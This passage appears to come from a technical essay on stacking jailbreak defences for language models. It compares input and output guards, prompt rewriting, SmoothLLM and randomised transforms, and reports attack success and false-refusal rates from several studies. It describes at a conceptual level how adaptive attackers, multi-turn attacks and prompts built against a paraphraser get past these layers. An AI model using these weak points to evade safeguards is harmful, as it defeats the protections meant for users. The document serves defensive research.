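A developer can send the same refusal message whichever layer blocked the request, which removes the easiest source of feedback about individual layers. If the filters' misses are independent and the attacker has no other source of feedback, this could raise the number of tries an attacker needs from 300 towards a million.

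Hiding which layer refused does not make correlated filters independent, so it would not help in the example where 400 tries were enough. It also doesn't change how many attacks on a fixed list succeed. Even if the refusal message doesn't identify the layer, the delay may reveal it, because an input classifier can refuse before the model has written anything, while an output classifier may stop a response partway through. An attacker with a copy of one of the filters, such as a publicly released guard model, can get its verdicts without contacting the developer.

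Under Kerckhoffs's rule, a developer should therefore treat the extra effort for attackers as a bonus and not rely on it. Identical refusal messages also hurt honest users, who get no hint about why the system declined a harmless request or how to reword it.

### The same number of false refusals

Three filters that each block 1% of harmless requests together block between 1% and 3%. The total is 1% if they all block the same requests, 2.97% if their mistakes are independent, and 3% if no two block the same request. Ideally, the filters would miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests.

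These limits apply to veto layers that all judge the same text. Stacks with other kinds of layer are harder to predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack in which some layers alter the prompt. They measured each layer separately and estimated that the stack would decline 60% of harmless test requests, but it declined 83%.

A fair comparison for a stack that declines 3% of harmless requests is a single filter strict enough to decline 3% too. Comparing the stack with a filter that declines only 1% makes the stack look better than it is.

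A simple model with two filters shows how much the measured benefit of stacking depends on the single filter used as the baseline. Each filter gives every request a score, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for attacks. A filter that declines requests scoring above 2.33 declines 1% of harmless requests and misses 25% of attacks. Lowering the threshold to 2.05 raises the share of harmless requests declined to 2% and cuts the share of attacks missed to 17%.

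Two such filters that each decline 1% of harmless requests also decline about 2% together if either can block a request and their false refusals rarely overlap. By the joint-miss formula, they miss 6% of attacks if their misses are independent, compared with 17% for the stricter filter. But at a correlation of about 0.58 they miss 17% too, and above that the stricter filter is better. Karne's best pair of monitors likewise lost most of its lead over the best single monitor once that monitor had the same false-refusal rate.

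### Pooling scores instead of voting

Blocking a request when any one filter flags it wastes information, because the rule ignores how far each score is from its threshold. In the model, a request that scores 2.2 on both filters is allowed because both thresholds are 2.33. Yet if the two scores are independent for harmless requests, only about one harmless request in 5,000 would score at least 2.2 on both.

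A developer could instead add the two scores and block any request whose total exceeds 2.9. This declines 2% of harmless requests, as before, but catches the request that scored 2.2 twice. If the filters' scores are independent among attacks and among harmless requests, the three options compare as follows:

| Rule, with 2% false refusals | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One filter with a lower threshold | 17% |
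| Two filters, either can block | 6% |
| Two filters, scores added | 1.4% |

Adding the scores still helps when they are correlated. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 among both attacks and harmless requests, the pooled rule misses about 8% of attacks. The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no other rule based on these two scores misses fewer attacks in this model at the same rate of false refusals.

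That guarantee assumes a fixed mix of attacks, but an adaptive attacker can exploit the way the scores are added. An attacker who drives one filter's score down to −3 can get through with a score as high as 5.9 on the other. Under a veto rule, that second score alone would have blocked the request. Low scores from other filters can also outweigh a high score from a specialist filter that detects one kind of attack almost perfectly. A developer can limit both problems by adding up moderate scores but letting any single very high score block the request, though this means a few more false refusals or a slightly higher threshold for the total.

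## Combinations tested against a fixed set of attacks

Developers can find out how often two filters miss the same attacks only by testing them. Luo and Han ran the most systematic test of combinations, using 15 published jailbreak defences alone and together.

### Fifteen defences and five attacks

The defences are input guards, which check the prompt; prompt modifications, which add text to it; and output guards, which check the response together with the prompt. Luo and Han left out safety training and other methods that usually require access to the model's weights.

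To choose the attacks, Luo and Han tried 19 published jailbreaks on six undefended models. Each attack was a single message from a user who sees only the model's answers. They sorted the attacks into five families and gave every attack in a family the same number of tries per request, from 5 for simple templates to 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. An attack succeeded on a request if any try got a harmful answer. They dropped one family, which asks the model to play a fixed character, because it did worse than plain requests on the more advanced models. They kept five attacks from the other four families.

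Luo and Han then ran these five attacks against the defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, using 100 harmful requests. Both models are old and easy to break. Without a defence, each attack succeeded on at least 91% of the requests. This left plenty of room to measure improvement, but the models' trained refusals contributed very little protection. The judge agreed with Luo and Han's own labels on 82% of sampled answers from undefended models and 90% of sampled answers from defended ones.

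Luo and Han report the average percentage cut in attack success across all five attacks and both models. For example, lowering an attack's success rate from 100% to 30% is a 70% cut.

### Pairs of guards

If two guards missed attacks independently, the shares they let through would multiply. Prompt Guard 2, a very small classifier from Meta, cut attack success by 54.0%, and OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-safeguard cut it by 70.1%. They let through 46.0% and 29.9%, which multiply to 13.8%, so the predicted cut for the pair is 86.2%. The table compares this prediction with the measured result for four pairs.

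| Pair | Cut by each alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, on the prompt | 54.0%, 70.1% | 86.2% | 82.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and a likelihood filter, on the prompt | 54.0%, 19.2% | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the response | 67.0%, 70.8% | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on the response | 70.8%, 67.2% | 90.4% | 81.4% |

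Three of the four pairs did worse than predicted, but the prediction is rough because it multiplies averages over very different attacks. With Llama Guard 3 checking Vicuna's responses, one attack succeeded on 4% of requests and another on 97%. Multiplying for each attack and model separately, then averaging, gives a predicted cut of 83.6% for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, compared with a measured 83.7%. For Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, it gives 80.3%, compared with a measured 82.3%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from some attacks being hard for both guards, as Eckhardt and Lee's model of redundant programs would suggest.

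Even this closer match does not show that the guards miss individual texts independently. An attacker with many tries needs only one success, so two guards may each fail on the same request by missing different tries, both of which the pair would stop. This makes the guards look more independent than they are. Luo and Han also report results per try for one attack on GPT-3.5. In 500 tries, 10 harmful answers got past Llama Guard 3, 16 got past WildGuard and 9 got past both. If the guards missed answers independently, fewer than one would be expected to get past both.

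A filter that is weak on average can still help in a combination. The likelihood filter stopped almost all of one attack, which adds improbable text to the request, but had almost no effect on the other four. Prompt Guard 2 stopped two of those four completely but missed most of the attack that the likelihood filter caught. Together, the two filters did better than expected from their averages.

Adding more guards of the same kind brought smaller gains. All four output guards together cut attack success by 87.6%, only 3.9 points more than the best pair. All four input guards together cut it by 95.4%.

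The strongest single guard was WildGuard on the prompt, with a cut of 79.9%. Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard were each weaker alone, but together they achieved a slightly larger cut of 82.3%. The pair also reduced answer quality less, by 7.0% compared with 9.6% for WildGuard, averaged over three newer models. Luo and Han measured quality by having a language model compare answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. However, the pair has nearly three times as many parameters as WildGuard. Luo and Han also did not vary the guards' thresholds, so a retuned WildGuard might have closed the gap.

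### The order of two prompt modifications

Prompt modifications reduced attack success much less than guards did. A reminder to answer responsibly cut it by 18.1% alone, and ten examples of refusals cut it by 12.1% alone. Together they cut it by 21.9% with the reminder first and by 30.5% with the examples first. Adding a third modification to the reminder-first order raised the cut only to 27.6%, so it helped less than swapping the first two.

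About two-thirds of this difference came from a single attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded on 78% of requests in one order and 22% in the other. That gap is too large to be chance. But across the other nine combinations of attack and model, the order with the better average did better in four, worse in four and equally well in one. That order also reduced answer quality more, by 13.9% compared with 9.7%. These results give no general rule for choosing the order.

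### Stacks that cross stages

Luo and Han next combined the best configurations from different stages and recommended three stacks for developers with different priorities.

| Recommended stack | Cut in attack success | Loss of answer quality | Added delay | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 86.7% | 9.6% | none | 7.1 billion |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the prompt; Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the response | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.48 s | 35.1 billion |
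| The same four guards, plus a reminder in the prompt and GuardReasoner on the response | 97.4% | 9.2% | 2.16 s | 43.1 billion |

The strongest recommended stack reduced attack success to 2.6% of its original level, compared with 20.1% for WildGuard alone on the prompt. Both reduced answer quality by about the same amount. Luo and Han also tested a stack that reduced attack success to 1.8% of its original level, but it lowered quality by 14.3%. Most of the two-second delay comes from GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

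The quality losses overlapped much more than the protection did. The two input guards in the middle row lowered quality by 7.0% on their own and the two output guards by 7.4%, but all four together lowered it by only 7.8%. Presumably the input and output guards block many of the same harmless requests but catch different attacks.

Small differences between these stacks are unreliable. Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard together stopped one attack completely, but the same attack succeeded on 3% of requests after Luo and Han added two output guards. The added guards can only block, so they could not have let more attacks through on identical texts. Either the runs differed or the results contain an error.

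Luo and Han also tried the recommended stacks on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 mostly new harmful requests. The strongest stack cut attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini. But the Gemini figure is an average over five attacks. Four never succeeded, while the fifth still worked on 33 of the 200 requests, and an attacker would choose that one.

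The results for the two newer models also show how much a stack's rate of false refusals depends on the harmless requests used to test it. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the strongest stack declined 7.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.0% for Gemini. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, both applied to the prompt, together declined 1.2%, so WildGuard alone must have declined at most 1.2%. The strongest stack gave more protection than WildGuard alone but wrongly refused at least six times as many of these prompts.

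On ordinary instructions, however, Gemini's answer quality fell by 0.5% with the strongest stack and by 10.1% with Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard. The large stack was therefore both safer and less disruptive for everyday use. For a service that receives many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, a fair comparison would require making WildGuard stricter until it also declined about 8% of them. Luo and Han did not run that test.

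### Another guard or something different

A developer who already has two guards can add more guards or add a different kind of layer. Luo and Han's results allow several comparisons of these options from the same starting points.

| Starting with | Adding | Cut before | Cut after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards | A reminder in the prompt | 82.3% | 85.6% |
| Two input guards | A likelihood filter | 82.3% | 87.2% |
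| Two input guards | WildGuard on the prompt | 82.3% | 94.2% |
| Two input guards | Two output guards | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Two output guards | A reminder in the prompt | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Two output guards | Two more output guards | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| Two output guards | Two input guards | 83.7% | 94.6% |

Developers who start with output guards gain far more by adding input guards than by adding more output guards. The four output guards are all vulnerable to an attack that places the harmful request among other tasks. This attack still succeeded on 53% of requests when all four checked Vicuna's responses, but checking the prompts with Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard reduced this to 9%.

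When input guards are already in place, adding a different kind of layer improves safety little more than adding another input guard. Adding WildGuard to the other input guards worked almost as well as adding two output guards, although it reduced answer quality more (a total loss of 9.9%, compared with 7.8%). The reminder was different from every guard and added little or nothing. How well a layer stops the attacks that the others miss seems to matter more than whether it is a new kind of layer. However, the layers in the table also differ in size and strength, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

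Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, found a much larger benefit from mixing methods. They tested LLaVA-1.5, an older family of models that accept images. On one set of harmful requests, the smaller model refused 12% with a reminder to be responsible, 15% with examples of safe behaviour in its prompt, and 18% with both. After fine-tuning on safety examples instead, it refused 20%, and with both the fine-tuning and the examples in its prompt, it refused 60%.

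Two independent veto layers with refusal rates of 15% and 20% would together stop only 32% of attacks. Prompts and training can do better because they influence the same decision inside the model. Together they may cause a refusal that neither would cause alone, much as adding two filters' scores can catch a request that falls just below both thresholds. Long and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since both methods generally raised the probability of refusal for both harmful and harmless requests.

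The gain did not carry over to their other benchmark. There, the model refused 37% and 50% of harmful requests with the same two methods alone and 65% with both, slightly less than expected if the methods blocked requests independently. With both methods, it answered 77% of harmless requests, down from 95% with the examples alone and 88% with the training alone.

### Layers that weaken other layers

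In *Blind, Not Weak*, adding a layer that decodes disguised requests made one guard, Llama Guard 3, less effective. At least one of eleven attacks succeeded on 66% of requests without the decoder and 78% with it. Llama Guard 3 had blocked 94% of requests disguised as computer code, but it blocked only 21% after the decoder turned the code into prose. The guard checked only the prose, while the model still received the original code. When the guard checked both versions, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell to 49%.

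In the same study, WildGuard with the decoder, checking both versions of each request, let attacks succeed on 43% of requests. Adding a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote among the answers reduced this to 30%, the lowest rate in the study. The two defences had largely different weaknesses. The added layer blocked attacks on 24 requests where they had previously succeeded, but attacks now succeeded on 11 requests where they had previously failed.

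Even so, the combined system declined 84% of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, compared with 26% for the undefended model. The researchers tested the combination with only one guard and one model. None of the 30 configurations in their main experiment brought attack success to 40% or below while declining fewer than 70% of these prompts. Changing the guards' thresholds mostly lowered one of these rates while raising the other.

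A rewriting layer can also weaken the model's own refusals. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of guards used one at a time, tested SmoothLLM, which sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the responses. On Llama 3, SmoothLLM raised the success rate of one set of attack prompts from 23% to 89%. It lowered the success rate of some other attacks, including one that adds optimised text to the request, which fell from 13% to 2%.

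Training can cause similar conflicts within the model. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of protections, one after the other, to six open-weight models. Each pair addressed two of three risks: harmful answers, leaks of memorised data and stereotyping. In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the later protection reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the earlier protection. Safety training came first in 48 of the pairs, and 18 of these had such a conflict.

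How one kind of training affected another depended on the model and the order. Training a small Gemma model to forget private data undid 70% of the improvement from earlier safety training, but the same sequence strengthened the safety protection in a larger Gemma model. In a small Llama model, one method of forgetting data undid 31% of the safety improvement when it followed safety training, but safety training did not weaken the forgetting when the order was reversed. Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once, so their count does not establish how common such conflicts are. Since most stacks include trained refusals as a layer, a developer still has reason to retest them after training a model for another purpose.

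### The cost of layers when nobody attacks

Most requests are harmless, so a stack's overhead matters even when no one is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this overhead for defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an AI agent stores and later trusts. The test used only ordinary conversations. Two of the four defences looked for known attack phrases or checked where a message came from. The other two used a language model, one to screen messages before storage and one to judge each memory when the agent retrieved it.

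Screening messages increased token use by 1.5%, and judging memories increased it by 3.0%. All four defences together added 4.5%, the sum of the two. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any defence or from the stack, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The phrase matcher and the source check never blocked anything, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when four layers all intervene often.

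Many mistakes also did not show up in the accuracy scores. Used alone, the defence that judged retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of the withheld memories and found good reason to distrust only 2. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one only 3 times.

Combining the defences initially broke one of them. Bhowmik's program wrapped each defence around the next, which left the defence that judged memories without access to the memory store. That defence failed on every question until Bhowmik repaired the program. The failure was easy to notice because it produced errors, but a layer that stopped working without producing errors could leave a stack weaker than its developer believed.

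### Attacks missing from the list

Luo and Han chose their five attacks for their success against undefended models. An attack that does poorly against those models but gets past a particular guard would not have reached the second stage of the study. They acknowledge this, but argue that choosing attacks for each defence would invite accusations of cherry-picking and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources.

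They also excluded attacks that unfold over several messages. In *SoK*, one such attack succeeded on 91% of requests against an unguarded Llama 3, and on 64% to 97% when a single guard was added, depending on the guard. With WildGuard or GuardReasoner, both part of Luo and Han's strongest stack, the success rate was 92% or higher whether the guard checked the prompt or the response. *SoK* did not test the whole stack against this attack, and a 97.4% cut in the success of single-message attacks is not evidence that the stack would stop it.

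An average over attacks also understates what an attacker can do by trying all of them. In *Blind, Not Weak*, the average attack succeeded on less than a quarter of requests against the best single guard for each of the two models, but at least one of the eleven attacks succeeded on 66% of requests for one model and 82% for the other. Against Luo and Han's strongest stack on GPT-3.5, the five attacks succeeded on 2.8% of requests on average, but the attacks' individual success rates imply that at least one succeeded on between 7% and 14% of requests.

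Finally, a fixed set of attacks leaves out adaptive attackers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a six-layer stack as a whole, they succeeded on 6.3% of requests, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the overlap between the layers' separate failures.

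## Tests of layers that rewrite or randomise the prompt

Rewriting layers come closest to the mixing stage of a cipher because they change the text. In 2023 the best-known automated jailbreak used a search program to find a string of gibberish that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. Researchers designed the first rewriting layers only to counter this kind of attack. They hoped that rewriting the prompt would ruin the string but leave the request readable, so the model would refuse it as usual.

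### Paraphrasing and retokenising

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two ways of rewriting or randomising the prompt. In the first, another language model paraphrases the prompt, and the protected model receives only the paraphrase. The paraphraser usually keeps the request and drops the gibberish. The table gives attack success rates for three small models.

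| Model | Request with gibberish | The same, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which answers nearly every harmful request even without an attack. Paraphrasing can remove the wording that hides a harmful request, but the model or a later filter still has to refuse it. Alpaca improved slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and so also acted as a veto layer.

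Rewording the prompts lowered answer quality by about 10% on ordinary instructions, and by 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally ChatGPT answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then replied by thanking the user for the information.

The second method, retokenising, leaves every letter in place. A model reads text as tokens, and its tokeniser normally builds long tokens by merging short ones. A retokeniser skips some of these merges at random, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The model can still read ordinary text, but a gibberish string may depend on particular tokens. When Jain and colleagues skipped 40% of merges, attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. On a third model, Falcon, it rose from 70% to 78%. On a benchmark of answer quality, Vicuna's score fell from 54 to 48 and Guanaco's from 53 to 49.

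Retokenising also made Vicuna answer more harmful requests that carried no attack, 11% instead of 6%. Jain and colleagues suspect that trained refusals work less well on unfamiliar tokens. The proof that rewriting cannot make later layers easier to break does not apply here, because users type text and cannot choose how the tokeniser splits it.

### Attackers who expect a paraphrase

An attacker who knows about a paraphraser can search for a text whose paraphrase is the attack string. Jain and colleagues showed that this can work when the attacker has the paraphraser's weights. In their example, the paraphraser reproduced all ten tokens of the attack string. They expected the search to be much harder against a paraphraser that the attacker cannot inspect.

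*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested an attacker who plants a document and wants it retrieved by a system that looks up documents for a language model. Paraphrasing the user's query typically made retrieval of the planted document less than 10% worse. When the attacker optimised the document against several paraphrases of the query, the attack worked at least as well as it had without the defence. These figures do not carry over to jailbreaks, because retrieving a document is a different task from getting past a refusal. But the attacker did not need to know which paraphrase the system would use, and an attacker could try the same approach against any layer that rewrites prompts at random.

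### Changing characters and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, relied on a weakness of the gibberish strings. Changing a tenth of a string's characters was often enough to make it fail. Their defence works in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a random share of the characters in each, for example 10%.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Classify each answer as a jailbreak or not.
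4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

The classifier in the third step is a kind of output filter. If it could reliably recognise harmful answers, the developer could block them without a vote. The vote is more useful when the check is crude, such as a search for phrases models use when they refuse.

Without a defence, the gibberish attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes fluent prompts. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

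Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. The usual search method cannot work directly through random character changes, so they optimised gibberish strings against a simplified stand-in for SmoothLLM and then used them on the real defence. These strings did no better than ones optimised in the ordinary way. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack still used the kind of string that SmoothLLM was built to break.

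SmoothLLM generates a full answer for each copy of the prompt, so twenty copies take about twenty times as much computation as one answer. With twenty copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna and from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2. Changing more characters generally lowered quality further.

### A vote with numbers

SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that an attack string is *k*-unstable, meaning that it fails if at least *k* of its characters change and works otherwise.

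Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, of which 100 are gibberish, and the attack fails if 8 or more of those 100 change. SmoothLLM replaces 20 characters of each copy with different ones, chosen at random from the whole prompt. On average 10 of the replacements land in the gibberish, and the chance that at least 8 do is about 88%. Each copy therefore has a chance *p* of about 12% of still producing a jailbreak. With five copies, the attack wins the vote if at least three copies produce one, which has probability

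10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 1.4%.

The table gives the same calculation for other values of *p* and for eleven copies.

| Chance that one altered copy produces a jailbreak | Attack wins with 5 copies | Attack wins with 11 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4% | 0.08% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |

Taking a vote over more altered copies of a prompt strengthens the defence if the model usually refuses them, but helps the attacker if it usually complies. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general theory of such defences, in which the vote is reliable if each altered copy defeats the attack often enough, and the required rate falls as more copies are used.

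The guarantee therefore depends on how fragile the attack is. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Vicuna and Llama 2 and found that attack success declined gradually as more characters changed, with no threshold at which attacks suddenly stopped working. In one of their fitted curves, just under 10% of attacks still worked after ten characters had changed, and the curve levelled off at about 4%.

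They proposed a weaker assumption, that a string with *k* or more changes still works with probability at most *ε*. In the example above, setting *ε* to 10% adds a tenth of the 88% to the original 12%, which raises *p* to about 21%. The attack then wins a five-copy vote 6.4% of the time instead of 1.4%. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but the developer has to estimate *ε* from known attacks, and an attacker can look for a string that is less fragile than the known ones.

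### Jailbreaks with nothing to break

A fluent jailbreak may not depend on exact wording. If the attacker wraps the request in a story, changing a few letters leaves the story intelligible, and a faithful paraphrase preserves it.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources on six open-weight models. The defences included SmoothLLM, which changes characters in the prompt, and a successor that rewords the prompt instead. Neither lowered the jailbreaks' average success rate. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which introduced the successor, had reported that it gave the best balance of robustness and answer quality among the defences compared, on three models and three attacks.

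| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Reword and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

The other four models refused every one of these prompts without a defence, so only Phi-4 and Granite left room for improvement.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that such defences sometimes make models less safe, but their data better support the finding that the defences failed to help. In the same experiment, the attack success rate on a DeepSeek model rose from 0% to 11% with a defence that can only block prompts, which cannot make an attack more likely to succeed. Random variation or mistakes by the judge could therefore also account for much of the 14-point rise on Phi-4.

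This experiment used fixed prompts from people who were not trying to beat these defences. An adaptive attacker who started from the same list would have done at least as well.

### Deleting text before a classifier

Erase-and-Check, the defence that seemed to raise DeepSeek's rate, combines rewriting with a classifier. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, checks every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If an attacker appends up to 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request and the defence deletes up to 20, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch such attacks at least as often as the classifier catches plain harmful requests. Unlike SmoothLLM's guarantee, this guarantee holds even if the gibberish still works after some of its characters are changed.

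Erase-and-Check only works if the disguise is at the end of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues tested it on fluent jailbreaks with three limits on how much text it could delete. The jailbreaks succeeded 13.2% of the time at each limit, about the same as with no defence. In all 1,800 runs, the classifier flagged either every version of a prompt or none, so deleting text never exposed a request that the classifier had missed.

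Rewriting a prompt can change a classifier's verdict when it reveals hidden content, as the decoder in *Blind, Not Weak* did, with both good and bad effects. Deleting the end of a story reveals nothing if the harmful meaning runs through the whole story.

### Chaining weak transformations

The closest earlier trial of Shannon's idea in machine learning was on image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Blurring, adding noise or reducing the number of colours can remove some of these changes, but attackers had learned to beat each of these defences.

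Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, asked whether many weak transformations could form one strong defence. According to the team's side of the story in NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, they collected 25 transformations and confirmed that they could defeat each one every time. For each image, the defence chose up to ten at random and applied them in a random order. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences of *k* transformations chosen from *n* as *n*!/(*n* − *k*)!. For ten out of 25, that is about 1.2 × 10¹³, not counting each transformation's random settings.

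The results on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, looked impressive:

| Classifier | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
| 5 random transformations | 65% | 16% |
| 10 random transformations | 65% | 36% |

Adversarial training, the strongest rival defence at the time, trains the classifier on attacked images. Using ten transformations made the classifier 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training did, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 11 points compared with no defence. Testing all the attacks took almost a year of computing on one of NVIDIA's specialised machines. NVIDIA compares this to cryptography, where a defence doesn't have to be impossible to break if breaking it takes too much computing.

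Three years later, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) that the attack had been too weak. Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to an image affect the classifier's output. Some transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and used the networks' gradients instead. The imitations were poor. For example, cropping can move parts of an image a long way, but the networks could move them only about ten pixels.

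Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence and tested it on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The classifier was right on 52% of images when the attack used the imitations, but on only 25% when it used true gradients wherever they existed. Even a crude attack that treated the transformations as if they did nothing was stronger than the one with the imitations, leaving the classifier right on 36%.

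They then tried to build the best defence of this type, using a pool of 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and tuning the settings automatically. Its accuracy was 71% under the standard attack but only 6% under a better attack that they designed. Two classifiers with adversarial training and no random transformations kept 37% and 33%, while combining adversarial training with random transformations gave 9%. On a second set of smaller images, the combination reached 41%, still below the 45% and 47% of the two classifiers without random transformations.

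On both sets of images, many weak layers together did worse than the strongest single defence, and adding them to that defence did not improve it. The combination might do better with training against stronger attacks, but Sitawarin and colleagues could not run their attack for long enough at every training step. The attacker in these tests also knew the classifier's weights and could make only tiny changes to each image, whereas someone writing a jailbreak usually knows less about the system and can change the prompt more freely.

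The defence did much of what Shannon recommended by repeatedly applying simple operations of different kinds. But a good cipher leaves nothing recognisable to anyone without the key, whereas the classifier still had to recognise the transformed picture. Every chain of transformations therefore had to preserve the features that identify a dog, for example, and the attacker could look for changes that the chains also preserved.

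### Why fresh randomness is not a key

An attacker cannot predict which transformations a randomised defence will pick next, which makes the choice look like a secret key. But the attacker can run the defence many times and work with the average. *Stochastic Security* (2020) puts this in a formula. If *T* is the random transformation and *f* is the classifier behind it, then

*F*(*x*) = the average of *f*(*T*(*x*)) over all random choices.

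*F* contains no randomness. An input that fools *F* by a wide margin also fools most of the random versions, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need to predict any of them. A cipher's key prevents this because the sender chooses it once and keeps it. An attacker who averages a message's encryptions over all possible keys learns nothing about the key in use.

Randomness may also contribute little to a defence. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* examined an image defence that adds random noise and then cleans the picture with a neural network. Under attack, the original defence kept 88% accuracy. It kept 67% with the same noise every time and 83% when alternating between two noise patterns, while three patterns matched the original. Most of the protection therefore came from the cleaning. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020)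 likewise concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it. SmoothLLM has such a reason, because an attacker who knew which characters would change could avoid relying on them.

### What a secret would have to cover

A real key would have to stay hidden and remain the same across requests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) requires that any secret in a defence be easy for the developer to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system.

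Several researchers have tried adding layers that depend on a secret key to classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) describes one that follows Kerckhoffs's rule, so the method is public and only the key is secret. The paper reports that it worked well against attackers who lacked the key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defence that scrambles images with a key before they reach the classifier. Replacing that key means retraining the classifier, which would be very expensive for a large language model.

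*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes encrypting files with AES itself before a classifier examines them. The method encrypts each 16-byte block separately with the same key, so identical blocks stay identical after encryption. With all ten rounds of AES, these repetitions are almost the only pattern left for the classifier to learn. Using fewer rounds would leave more patterns for the classifier, and possibly for the attacker.

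For a language model, the key would first have to determine how the layer rewrites each prompt. A paraphraser that anyone can download has no such key. SmoothLLM has none either, since its method is public and it does not reuse its random choices from one request to the next.

The model's answers would also have to reveal nothing useful about the key, which is hard to arrange because a reply usually shows how the model understood the prompt. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a defence that rewrites prompts according to a rule, distinguishes attackers who know the rule from those who know only that such a rule exists. The second kind resembles someone who knows a cipher but not its key. *AlcaTRAz* claims no robustness against attackers who know the rule. Its experiments used fixed attacks, so they did not test whether hiding the rule would stop an attacker who searches for a way past it.

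Even a perfectly hidden key would be of little use if the same jailbreak worked under most keys. Suppose a secret key selects one of a million ways to paraphrase a prompt, and a certain story gets a harmful answer under 60% of them. An attacker who knows nothing about the key then has a 60% chance of success on the first try, whereas a random guess at an AES-128 key has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of being right. To make the attacker's chance small, the layer would have to change what the story means to the model, which would also change the meaning of harmless requests.

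## A seven-layer stack attacked by an adversary that adapts

Combinations of weak defences had failed against better attackers before Sitawarin and colleagues broke the random image transformations. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) broke three combined image defences using full knowledge of how each one worked.

They measured a defence by distortion, the size of the smallest change they could find that made the classifier wrong without the defence detecting it. A good defence would force an attacker to change an image so much that a person would notice.

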